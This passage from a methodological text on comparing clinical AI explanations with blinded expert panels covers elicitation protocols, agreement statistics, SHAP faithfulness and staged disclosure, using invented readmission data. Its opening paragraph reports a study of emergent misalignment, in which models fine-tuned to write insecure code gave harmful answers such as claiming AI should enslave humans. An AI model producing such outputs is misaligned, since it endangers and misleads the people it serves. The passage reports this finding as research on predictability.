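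Betley and colleagues took a similar precaution in AI safety research in 2025. They had found that language models fine-tuned on a narrow task, writing code with hidden security flaws, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. They named this pattern emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the actual ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the actual results highly surprising.

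Readers who know the finding can easily explain it, for example by supposing that the training taught the model to act as a malicious character. Without the survey, it would be hard to show that the finding had not been predictable. Running the survey after the experiments did no harm because the respondents hadn't seen the results. The invented results, like the unused features in the readmission questionnaire, kept respondents from knowing which items were real. The main weakness is that a rating of surprise is vaguer than a probability. "Very surprising" could mean a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance, and nobody can score the rating against what happened.

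### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Locked answers still need to be independent of each other. Averaging over several experts helps because their mistakes partly cancel out, which happens only if they make different mistakes. Let n be the number of experts and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If each expert's error has a variance of σ², the error of their average has a variance of

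σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent experts has a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five clinicians whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3 independent clinicians. At a correlation of 0.6, they are equivalent to about 1.5.

| Clinicians on the panel | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
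|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Adding experts soon stops helping, because the effective number of experts can never exceed 1/ρ. Five clinicians with a correlation of 0.1 have a higher effective number than thirty with a correlation of 0.3, so the developers gain more from keeping answers separate and varying whom they invite than from enlarging the panel.

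The earlier calculation, in which agreement among five blinded clinicians raised the probability that a relation is real from 50% to 91%, assumed that their answers were independent. If the formula shows that the five are equivalent to only 2.3 independent clinicians, their agreement raises the probability to about 74%. If they are equivalent to 1.5, it rises to about 67%. These figures are rough because the formula describes averages of estimates, not yes-or-no agreement, but the five clinicians' agreement is clearly much weaker evidence when their answers aren't independent.

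Collecting answers separately removes only the correlation between experts' errors that the study itself creates. If clinicians rate the features aloud together, the first to speak anchors the others, and a senior colleague's opinion may settle the matter. Showing everyone the same model output has a similar effect, as with the radiologists who agreed more with each other when they all saw it first. But clinicians who trained from the same textbooks will share some mistakes even if they answer separately. The developers can reduce these shared mistakes by inviting people from different hospitals and professions. A pharmacist, a community nurse and a geriatrician probably make more varied mistakes than three cardiologists from one department.

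Estimating ρ, the correlation between experts' errors, requires questions with known answers. Agreement among experts does not measure ρ, because experts who are all correct also agree. Without such questions, the developers can report the result for several plausible values of ρ, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

### Four protocols

Keeping panel members from talking also has a drawback, because one clinician may know a fact that would change the others' minds. Several expert elicitation procedures combine private answers with some exchange between experts.

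| Protocol | Private answers | Exchange between experts | Revision | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi method | Anonymous questionnaire | The organiser circulates a summary, often with reasons | In private, over two or more rounds | Usually the median, or the share who agree |
| Sheffield framework (SHELF) | Each expert's own probabilities | A facilitator reveals the answers and leads a discussion | By the group together | One agreed probability distribution |
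| IDEA protocol | A best estimate and a range | Experts see each other's anonymised estimates and discuss them | In private, once | The average of the revised estimates |
| Cooke's classical model | Estimates with ranges, including for questions with known answers | None about the answers | None | An average weighted by performance on the known questions |

All four begin with private answers. They differ in whether experts then influence one another and in who decides the final result.

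Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s, and medical panels often use it to write guidelines. It lets experts learn from each other without knowing who said what, which limits the influence of rank. In Rowe and Wright's 1999 review of the experiments, Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. They were more accurate than groups that talked freely in five studies, less accurate in one and equal in two.

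Many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about specialists. The answers in a Delphi study nearly always converge, and experts may move towards the median because they have learned something or because they are tired of disagreeing. Developers who report that 90% of clinicians agreed after three rounds should also report how many agreed after the first.

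SHELF, which Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield, relies more on discussion than the other methods do. After the experts answer privately, the facilitator asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This lets experts agree on a joint answer without giving up their own views, and it produces a record of their reasoning. Few studies have scored SHELF's final distributions against known answers, partly because people tend to use it for quantities that nobody can measure soon. The case for it is therefore based mainly on what psychologists know about bias in groups, and a dominant expert or a clumsy facilitator could still distort the group's answer.

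In IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts discuss a question but each gives their own final answer, so nobody has to agree in public. In a 2018 test by Hemming and colleagues, 76 participants in eight groups estimated 14 quantities about the future of the Great Barrier Reef that the researchers could later check. The estimates tended to improve after discussion. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about a question twice, which would also help someone working alone.

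Roger Cooke's classical model has the most evidence from working experts. The experts answer some questions whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give a range that they think has, say, a 90% chance of containing the true value. Experts score well on statistical accuracy if the true values fall inside their ranges about as often as they said they would, and on informativeness if their ranges are narrow. The product of the two scores determines an expert's weight, and experts below a threshold of statistical accuracy get no weight.

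In 33 studies since 2006, 227 of 320 experts scored so low on accuracy that a conventional statistical test would reject their claimed probabilities. If all 320 had been well calibrated, only about 16 would have failed. At least one expert passed in 25 of the studies, which is why weighting experts by their scores can help. The weighted average had the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, an equally weighted average of the experts' distributions in three, and an average of their quantiles in four.

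The comparison favours the weighted average, because it uses the same questions that set the weights. When researchers set the weights on some questions and tested them on others, performance weighting still performed better, though its accuracy dropped. Practitioners of the method also produced nearly all of the data. The best-supported conclusion is that nobody should try to pick the best experts by reputation. In the few studies where experts rated each other, those ratings were negatively correlated with performance.

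### What discussion adds

If clinicians answer privately, their colleagues can't correct misunderstandings that the clinicians don't know they have. Someone who had entered intensive-care data, for example, could have told the clinicians in the study by Gennatas and colleagues how the database recorded ventilated patients' coma scores. Discussion also brings out knowledge that only one person has, such as a change in the community nurses' weekend rota, and makes experts defend ratings they gave out of habit.

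Whether keeping answers separate makes a group more accurate seems to depend on what people would otherwise exchange. In a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students answered factual questions several times. When students saw others' estimates between rounds, but not their reasons, their answers grew more alike without becoming more accurate as a group. In a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, 5,180 people at a live event answered general-knowledge questions alone and then discussed some of them in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual first answers. Discussion probably helped because it let people judge each other's reasons, whereas people who see only numbers can do little except move towards them. The groups also worked independently, so one group's mistakes could offset another's.

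Discussion often fails to bring out what only one person knows, because groups tend to spend their time on information everybody already has. A facilitator can counter this by asking each clinician in turn for one thing the others may not have seen. Like the elicitor, and for the same reason, the facilitator must not know the model's ranking.

For the readmission study, something close to IDEA fits best, because the clinicians answer in ordered categories. SHELF and the classical model need numerical probabilities, which few clinicians would give with confidence for sixteen features. Twelve clinicians could rate the features on their own and lock their answers, then meet in three groups of four to discuss the features they disagree on most. Each clinician would then privately rate every feature again, and the developers would lock those answers too before anyone opened the ranking.

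Both sets of ratings are expectations, because no clinician has seen the model's output. The developers can use the first set to count how many clinicians thought of a feature unprompted and to see how much they disagreed. The second set is probably better informed, but the members of each group have influenced each other, so it is safer to treat that set as three judgements than as twelve.

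## Comparing the experts' expectations with the model's explanation

Five of the ten clinicians, chosen at random, saw the model's ranking of the eight readmission features before answering, and the other five answered without it. The developers now want to know how well each group's ranking agrees with the model's.

In the invented results below, the developers retrained the model one last time before the study, which moved day of discharge from second to third and kidney function from seventh to sixth. They ranked the features by each clinician's ratings, using paired comparisons to break ties, then ordered each group's features by average rank. They left out the eight features that the model doesn't use, because those features have no model rank.

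| Feature | Model | Blinded group | Exposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior admissions | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Heart failure | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Day of discharge | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Age | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Length of stay | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Kidney function | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Haemoglobin | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Number of medicines | 8 | 6 | 7 |

### Counting reversed pairs

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree by comparing every pair of items. Eight features make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature higher, and discordant if they put different features higher.

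tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average for random orders.

The blinded group reverses six of the model's 28 pairs. It puts heart failure above prior admissions, age and kidney function above day of discharge, kidney function and number of medicines above length of stay, and number of medicines above haemoglobin. Its tau is (22 − 6) / 28 = 0.57. The exposed group reverses only two pairs, putting age above day of discharge and number of medicines above haemoglobin, so its tau is (26 − 2) / 28 = 0.86.

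Eight features have 40,320 possible orders. Of these, 1,230 have six or fewer discordant pairs with the model's order, so a group that ordered the features at random would agree with the model at least as closely as the blinded group did about 3% of the time. Only 35 orders have two or fewer discordant pairs, a probability of about 0.1%. Both results are closer to the model's order than random ordering would usually be, but this is a weak test because nobody expects clinicians to order risk factors at random.

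### What the gap of 0.29 estimates

Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance, apart from whether they saw the model's ranking. The gap of 0.29 between the two taus therefore estimates how much seeing the ranking raises a group's agreement with the model. If the first five clinicians to volunteer had answered blind and the rest had seen the ranking, the gap would also include any difference between early and late volunteers.

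The 0.29 gap doesn't show why the exposed clinicians agreed more with the model. They ranked kidney function sixth, as the model does, while the blinded clinicians ranked it fourth. The exposed clinicians may have anchored on the model's ranking, or the ranking may have reminded them of a good reason to put kidney function sixth. The gap also doesn't show which group is closer to the truth, and developers can't subtract 0.29 from the agreement in another study to correct for exposure.

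With only ten clinicians, a gap this large could be due to chance. The two probabilities above don't test for that, because they compare each group with random ordering, not with the other group. The developers can test the gap by reshuffling the clinicians between the two groups. If seeing the ranking had no effect on anyone, each clinician would have given the same answers in either group, and the actual split would be one of 252 equally likely ways to divide ten people into two groups of five.

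Suppose that the blinded clinicians' own orders have 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 discordant pairs with the model's, and the exposed clinicians' orders have 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. The average tau is then 0.36 for the blinded clinicians and 0.64 for the exposed ones, again a gap of 0.29. The developers calculate this gap for all 252 ways of splitting the ten clinicians into two groups of five. Eight splits, including the actual one, have a gap at least this large in favour of the exposed group, so the one-sided probability is 8 / 252, or about 0.03. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles it to 0.06. With ten clinicians split this way, the smallest possible one-sided probability is 1 / 252, or 0.004.

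Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, found a similar effect of exposure. They asked 57 people, mostly graduate students in computer science or data science, whether a model's predictions about pupils' maths results were right, and why. For one pupil, 2 of 20 replies mentioned absences when the SHAP values were hidden, and 11 of 29 did when they were visible. The values seemed to affect people's reasoning for five of the 14 pupils. Weerts and colleagues examined closely only words whose frequency differed by more than 20 percentage points, so these five cases probably overstate the typical effect.

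### Direction

Tau doesn't measure whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about when two explanations disagree. Nineteen counted a difference in direction as disagreement, and 21 counted a difference in which features rank at the top. Krishna and colleagues used the answers to define several measures, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lists the formulas. One measure, sign agreement, is the share of the top features that appear in both lists with the same direction.

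For the readmission study, the developers need to know how the model's prediction changes with each feature. A SHAP value doesn't reliably show the direction of that change, as Kumar and colleagues demonstrate with a model that has one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². If x averages 0 and has a variance of 1, a person with x = 1 gets a SHAP value of +2, which seems to mean that raising x would raise the prediction. But the function peaks at 1, so raising x lowers it. The developers would do better to give the model the same two patients that the questionnaire described and see how its prediction differs between them. They can then translate the difference into the clinicians' categories, using cut-offs they chose beforehand.

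| Difference between the two patients | Model | Blinded group (median answer) |
|---|---|---|
| More prior admissions | Strongly raises | Strongly raises |
| Heart failure | Strongly raises | Strongly raises |
| Friday discharge | Strongly raises | Somewhat raises |
| Greater age | Somewhat raises | Strongly raises |
| Longer stay | Somewhat lowers | Somewhat raises |
| Poorer kidney function | Somewhat raises | Somewhat raises |
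| Lower haemoglobin | Neither | Neither |
| More medicines | Neither | Somewhat raises |

The model and the clinicians both give a direction for six features, and they agree on five. They disagree about length of stay, perhaps because the clinicians see a long stay as a sign of serious illness, while the model has learned that patients who leave early often come back. Sign agreement for the top five features would miss this disagreement because length of stay is not in the clinicians' top five. The score would be 4 out of 5 whichever direction they had given for it. The developers should therefore compare directions for every feature.

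### Weighted kappa

Weighted kappa measures agreement between two sets of ordered categories. It counts a disagreement between "somewhat raises" and "strongly raises" as smaller than one between "somewhat lowers" and "strongly raises", and allows for agreement by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed disagreement / average disagreement expected by chance)

If each step along the scale counts as 1, the model and the clinicians are one step apart on three features and two steps apart on length of stay. The average observed disagreement across the eight features is 5 / 8 = 0.625. To find the disagreement expected by chance, the developers compare each of the model's eight answers with each of the clinicians' eight answers. The average distance over these 64 combinations is 1, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.625 ≈ 0.38.

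The result depends on the weights. Kappa is 0.29 if all disagreements count equally and 0.48 if the distances are squared, which is also common. Either set of distances assumes sizes for the steps between categories, which an ordinal scale does not define.

### How well the experts agree with each other

A tau of 0.57 is hard to interpret without knowing how well clinicians agree with each other. If two cardiologists typically agree at a tau of 0.5, we can't expect a model to match both of them at 0.9. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that plausibility measures should allow for several valid human explanations. Agreement among the blinded experts is a suitable benchmark.

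In the invented data, two blinded clinicians rank 6.6 pairs in opposite order on average, a tau of 0.53. A single blinded clinician's tau with the model averages only 0.36, so the model's order is more unusual than a typical colleague's. The group's tau with the model is higher, at 0.57, but it isn't comparable with 0.53 because averaging five clinicians' ranks removes some of their individual quirks.

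Kendall's W measures a whole panel's agreement with one number, from 0 if the ranks cancel out completely to 1 if everyone gives the same order. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses it to compare feature rankings from several models. W is 0.70 for the blinded clinicians and 0.76 for the exposed ones. Only the blinded group can serve as the benchmark, because seeing the model's ranking may have produced some of the exposed group's agreement.

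A study with a single expert can't measure how much experts agree with each other, so it has no benchmark for the model's agreement with that expert. *Temporal Fusion Nexus* (2026) compared SHAP values with one clinician's ratings for a model used after kidney transplants. The rank correlations were 0.62 for loss of the transplant, 0.54 for rejection and 0.42 for death. The paper calls the first of these "substantial alignment", but a second clinician might have agreed with the first at 0.9 or at 0.5. The model and the clinician differed most on the white blood cell count, and one clinician's ratings can't show which of them was unusual.

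Experts' agreement about how useful an explanation looks is not a benchmark either. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians rated several kinds of explanation of a heart-disease model after seeing them. Their ratings agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement). But they rated features of the display, such as its clarity, and didn't say beforehand which risk factors should matter.

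### Mismatches from correlated features

A mismatch between the clinicians' expectations and the model's explanation has at least four possible causes, and each needs its own check. Correlation between features is the easiest to investigate, because it only requires retraining the model.

Age and kidney function, for example, carry overlapping information, because laboratories usually estimate the kidneys' filtration rate with a formula that includes age. A model can predict equally well by relying mostly on either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, explain how gradient boosting, a very common method for tables of data, makes this choice almost arbitrarily. The method builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split patients by age, it removes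 much of the signal that age and kidney function share. What remains slightly favours age, so later trees tend to split on age again. After hundreds of trees, age has most of the credit, although a different random seed might have given it to kidney function.

Their simulations support this account. With groups of features correlated at 0.9, the rankings from one model with about 15,000 trees had an average rank correlation of 0.938 between repeated runs, compared with 0.977 when averaging many separately trained models with the same total number of trees. The difference was much larger on a set of breast cancer measurements, where the correlation was 0.38 for the usual practice of explaining the single best model and 0.93 with averaging.

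A different ranking method can't remove the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, a ranking can't have all three of these properties at once: being faithful to each model, staying stable when someone retrains the model, and being complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. Suppose that two equally good models exist, one relying more on age and the other more on kidney function. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. A faithful ranking must therefore either change with retraining or report a tie.

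In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the worst cells are almost identical measurements, and their order in the ranking differed between retrained models 48% of the time. Some of the instability in that experiment came from using a different test set each time, but most remained when the test set was fixed. Rankings were also unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets that Caraker and colleagues surveyed.

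The developers can check this by retraining the readmission model with different random seeds and counting how often age and kidney function swap ranks. If they often do, the developers should report them as tied, or add up their credit and ask the clinicians to rate them as a group. Any mismatch that then disappears came from the arbitrary division of credit. (A version of tau called tau-b adjusts for ties.) Caraker and colleagues recommend starting with five models and averaging at least 25 if a pair looks unstable. Even 25 may be too few, because averages of 25 models still disagreed about 30% of the time for the perimeter and area. The reported figure for averages of 50 models is zero, but there were only 50 models, so there was probably only one such average and nothing to compare it with.

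Credit can also look low because it is spread over several columns. The pneumonia model in Liu and colleagues' study had separate columns for initial systolic, lowest systolic and lowest diastolic blood pressure. It was a random forest, whose trees don't depend on one another, so correlated columns tend to share credit more evenly. A single blood pressure column might have ranked higher and changed the overlap between the two top tens.

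The type of model and the size of the training set can also change a ranking without any change in the patients. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), explanations of equally accurate models often highlight different features when the models are of different types, such as trees and linear models. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) found with five public datasets that explanations varied widely when the models had fewer than 128 training examples and converged as the number grew.

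### Mismatches from an unfaithful explanation

The explanation may also misrepresent what the model does. Calculating Shapley values requires estimating what the model would predict from only some of a patient's features, so the method has to fill in the rest. Kumar and colleagues show that both common ways of doing this have problems. One fills in values without regard to the known features, which creates impossible patients, such as a 25-year-old with a 90-year-old's kidneys. The model was not trained on such patients, but its predictions for them affect the explanation. Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on real cases but looked fair on the artificial ones. The other way fills in only realistic values, but it can credit a feature the model never uses because that feature is correlated with one it does use.

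Shapley values can also hide differences in size between inputs when a model multiplies features together. Suppose a prediction is the product of two independent inputs that both average zero. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each input has a Shapley value of 0.5. Clinicians who ranked the larger input first would disagree with this explanation without being wrong.

Heatmaps also have faults. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that in standard image classifiers, the heatmaps from every method tested depended mostly on simple image properties, such as brightness, and very little on the model.

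The developers can check faithfulness by swapping values between patients, as with day of discharge earlier. Swapping only between otherwise similar patients avoids most of the impossible combinations. If swapping kidney function changes the predictions more than swapping length of stay does, but SHAP ranks kidney function lower, SHAP may be wrong. They can also run SHAP on a formula they wrote themselves, where they know how much each feature counts. For heatmaps, they can train a second model on images with shuffled labels, so it has nothing real to learn. If its heatmaps look the same as the first model's, the developers can learn little about either model from them.

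*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes two competing definitions of faithfulness. One requires the model's computation to use the features that the explanation names, and the other requires the model's score to fall when those features are removed. An explanation can meet one definition without meeting the other. For the readmission study, the second definition is closer to the clinicians' question about what changes a patient's risk.

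Some developers turn to a second explanation method when the first looks wrong. This rarely resolves the doubt, because methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 24 data scientists about how they handle conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

### Mismatches from a spurious relation or a mistaken expert

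If the model's ranking stays much the same after retraining and the explanation passes its tests, the disagreement is probably about the patients themselves. Either the model has learned a pattern that isn't real, or the clinicians are wrong.

Suppose some patients who go home on a Friday return on Monday for a planned scan, and a clerk records the visit as an unplanned readmission. Friday discharge then predicts readmission at this hospital. The model is accurate on the hospital's test data and SHAP faithfully credits day of discharge, but the clinicians are still right to be sceptical. The developers could find the mistake by reading twenty Friday records. They could also train a version without day of discharge and test both versions at this hospital and at one that records visits differently. If leaving the feature out lowers accuracy only at the first hospital, the relation is probably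 spurious, or at least local.

Clinicians can be wrong too, like the intensive-care doctors who overestimated the danger of being over eighty. The blinded group thinks that taking more medicines raises the risk, but the model gives the number of medicines almost no weight. To find out which is right, the developers again need an independent standard, preferably a trial in which pharmacists cut unnecessary medicines for some patients and not for others. Comparing similar patients at other hospitals is easier but gives weaker evidence, since people who take many medicines are usually sicker in ways that their records don't show.

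Sometimes the experts' expectations and the model's explanation differ without either being wrong, as may have happened with immunodeficiency in the pneumonia study. Having the model assess the same two patients as the clinicians prevents most of these disagreements.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that scoring explanations by their agreement with experts penalises those that reveal a model's faults, because a faithful explanation can be implausible. The mismatch over Friday discharges would lower the explanation's score, even though it helps the developers by revealing the clerk's mistake.

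### What a match cannot show

The same four faults can also be present when the model and the clinicians agree. If both rank heart failure highly, the model may be using it as a sign of something else, just as the oxygen measure stood in for ventilation in the intensive-care study. Two correlated features can end up in the expected order by chance. An unfaithful heatmap can match a radiologist's view because both pick out the brightest part of the film. The clinicians and the model can also share a mistake, particularly if the hospital's records reflect what its clinicians believe.

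Agreement about familiar risk factors is especially weak evidence. The heart-disease model in the study of ten clinicians relied mostly on blood pressure and cholesterol, which the researchers noted fits clinical knowledge. Almost any model that worked at all would have relied on them too. Agreement is more informative when a blinded clinician predicts something that a poor model would be unlikely to find.

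People may nevertheless approve a model on this evidence alone. Kumar and colleagues describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson at a company whose managers judged a model useful based only on its list of important features, because several matched their business intuition. When other features looked odd, a data scientist told them that models don't process data the way humans do. As in the pneumonia study, the mismatches didn't count against the model.

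### Deciding on the analysis in advance

The invented rankings give very different impressions depending on how the developers measure agreement.

| Measure of agreement with the model | Blinded group | Exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Top three features in common | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Top five features in common | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
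| Top five features in the same position | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A developer could truthfully report the top three to show that exposure makes no difference, or Spearman's correlation to praise the model. Researchers have the same choice in real studies. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), the rankings of different models over all 47 features correlated at 0.83 to 0.98, mainly because the models agreed that most features barely matter. Their top fives had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.44, so two models typically shared about three of the five. Agreement on unimportant features could also inflate tau if the eight unused readmission features were added to the calculation.

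Researchers also need to decide in advance how they will describe their results, including what level of agreement they will call strong. Before their main experiment, Weerts and colleagues asked 20 students how each feature of a pupil would affect the prediction, and compared the answers with SHAP using a rank correlation that gives more weight to the largest effects. They described agreement as strong when the correlation was above 0.20, which many readers would call weak.

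The developers should therefore write down the analysis before they open the clinicians' answers, and date it together with the saved explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) provides a checklist for the model's side, which includes how the developers group the features and whether they use signed or absolute values. For the readmission study, the plan would also name:

- the main measure of agreement, and whether it includes the unused features
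- the treatment of ties and of "cannot say" answers
- whether the reshuffling test is one-sided or two-sided (0.03 or 0.06 in the example)
- the result that would count against the model, such as blinded clinicians agreeing with it much less than with each other
- the features that will go through all four checks

The last item should include some features that the model and the clinicians agree on. If the developers investigate only the mismatches, they will find the clerk's mistake about Fridays but could miss a similar mistake about prior admissions, which both the model and the clinicians rank near the top.

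## Showing the model's output and interpreting what changes

Once the developers have dated the analysis plan and locked the clinicians' ratings, they can show the clinicians the model's output. Any ratings the clinicians revise after that record their judgement with all the information in front of them, which is probably what the hospital will act on.

### Revealing the output in stages

If clinicians see the whole output at once, nobody can tell whether the prediction or the explanation changed their minds. The developers can separate the two:

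1. Each clinician gets a copy of their own locked ratings, so that nobody has to remember them.
2. The developers show the model's predictions for a set of past patients, along with its accuracy, and the clinician rates the features again.
3. The developers show the ranking and the direction of each feature's effect, and the clinician rates the features a third time.
4. At each stage the clinician gives a one-line reason for every rating, whether or not it has changed.

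Clinicians see the model's predictions before its explanations because an explanation usually reveals the prediction. A patient's SHAP values, for example, add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. A few clinicians should rate the features three times without seeing any output, because people change some answers when they rate again, even with no new information.

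One clinician's file might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Feature | Locked rating | After the predictions | After the ranking | Reason for the last rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday discharge | Neither | Neither | Somewhat raises | Community nurses start late after a weekend |
| Poorer kidney function | Strongly raises | Strongly raises | Somewhat raises | The model has it sixth |
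| Longer stay | Somewhat raises | Somewhat raises | Somewhat raises | Long stays mean sicker patients, whatever the model does |

The reasons a clinician gives for changing a judgement can't prove what influenced them, since people judge that badly, but the developers can check those reasons. For example, they can use the nurses' rota to see whether visits really start late. "The model has it sixth" contains no fact about patients, so the developers should treat a change made for that reason as deference to the model.

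Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used the same stages with 27 master's students solving visual puzzles. The students chose an answer alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw its explanation, and could revise each time. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence at these stages, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. After the explanation they were more confident but no more accurate, which the researchers could not have seen if they had shown the answer and explanation together. No group reconsidered the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from spending longer on it.

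*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that we cannot infer a person's reliance on an AI when their first answer already matched the AI's. In the invented results for the readmission study, the model and the blinded group gave the same category to four of the eight features, so only the other four can show how much clinicians rely on the model.

### How far an expert should move

Suppose a clinician and the model both estimate a patient's risk, and neither tends to be too high or too low. Let σ₁ be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the clinician's errors, σ₂ that of the model's, and ρ the correlation between the two. If the final estimate gives the model a weight of w, the variance of its error is

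(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is smallest when

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

which is the ideal weight of advice.

| Clinician's error (points) | Model's error (points) | Correlation | Ideal weight on the model | Error of the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
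| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |

In the fourth row, the clinician makes the best possible use of the advice by dropping their own estimate and adopting the model's. A large shift therefore does not prove bias, even when the clinician defers to the model completely.

At still higher correlations the ideal weight exceeds 1. With errors of 10 and 5 and a correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.33, so a clinician who says 40% and sees 60% should end at about 67%. This is because both usually err in the same direction and the clinician errs further, so the truth tends to lie beyond the model's estimate. Researchers who cap weights of advice at 1 would miss such cases.

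The formula is a poor target. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that these weights, which Bates and Granger introduced in 1969, have performed poorly in practice, and that simple combinations of forecasts often beat more sophisticated ones. One likely reason is that σ₁, σ₂ and ρ must be estimated, and the errors outweigh the benefit of the weighting. Estimating them is especially hard for readmission because the hospital never observes a patient's true risk, only whether the patient came back.

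The formula also assumes that the expert and the model estimate the same thing. This holds for a predicted risk, but a feature ranking describes the model, and is evidence about patients only to the extent that the model has learned something real about them. Clinicians should usually revise their judgements less after seeing a ranking than after seeing a prediction, though there is no equivalent formula for how much less.

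### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared the weight that 227 professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions with the weight they should have given them. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from past patients' chest X-rays. Some cases came with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history (which the AI had not used), some with both and some with neither. The researchers took the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

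To compare each radiologist's judgements of the same case with and without the AI, Agarwal and colleagues had one group read every case under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. These radiologists' judgements moved towards the AI's figure when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it in an earlier session, so the break seems to have been long enough to keep the earlier figure from influencing them.

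The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their probability estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, and only 48% of them were more accurate with the predictions than without them. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they were confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when they were uncertain.

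The researchers explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

Combining the evidence correctly would make b and d both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. They also mistakenly treated the AI's evidence as separate from their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

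Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then shows a figure that it gives four times as often to patients with the condition as to patients without it. If this evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the odds should rise fourfold to 1 to 1, or 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves only to about 30%. But if the AI's figure only reflects a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, it adds nothing, and the radiologist should stay at 20%. A radiologist who ignores this overlap moves to about 30% in both cases.

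The overlap can even reverse what the AI's figure means. Suppose the AI gives an X-ray a 30% probability of disease, but usually gives 60% to X-rays that look as suspicious to the radiologist. The 30% is then evidence against disease, even though it may look like evidence of disease because it is high compared with the average patient's probability. According to estimates in an earlier version of the paper, someone who ignored the overlap would update in the wrong direction in about a fifth of cases, and seeing the AI's output made the radiologists less accurate in those cases.

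Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this model, but it fitted the data much better than two versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. A small average shift is therefore no more reassuring than a large one, because these radiologists moved too little overall but too far in some cases.

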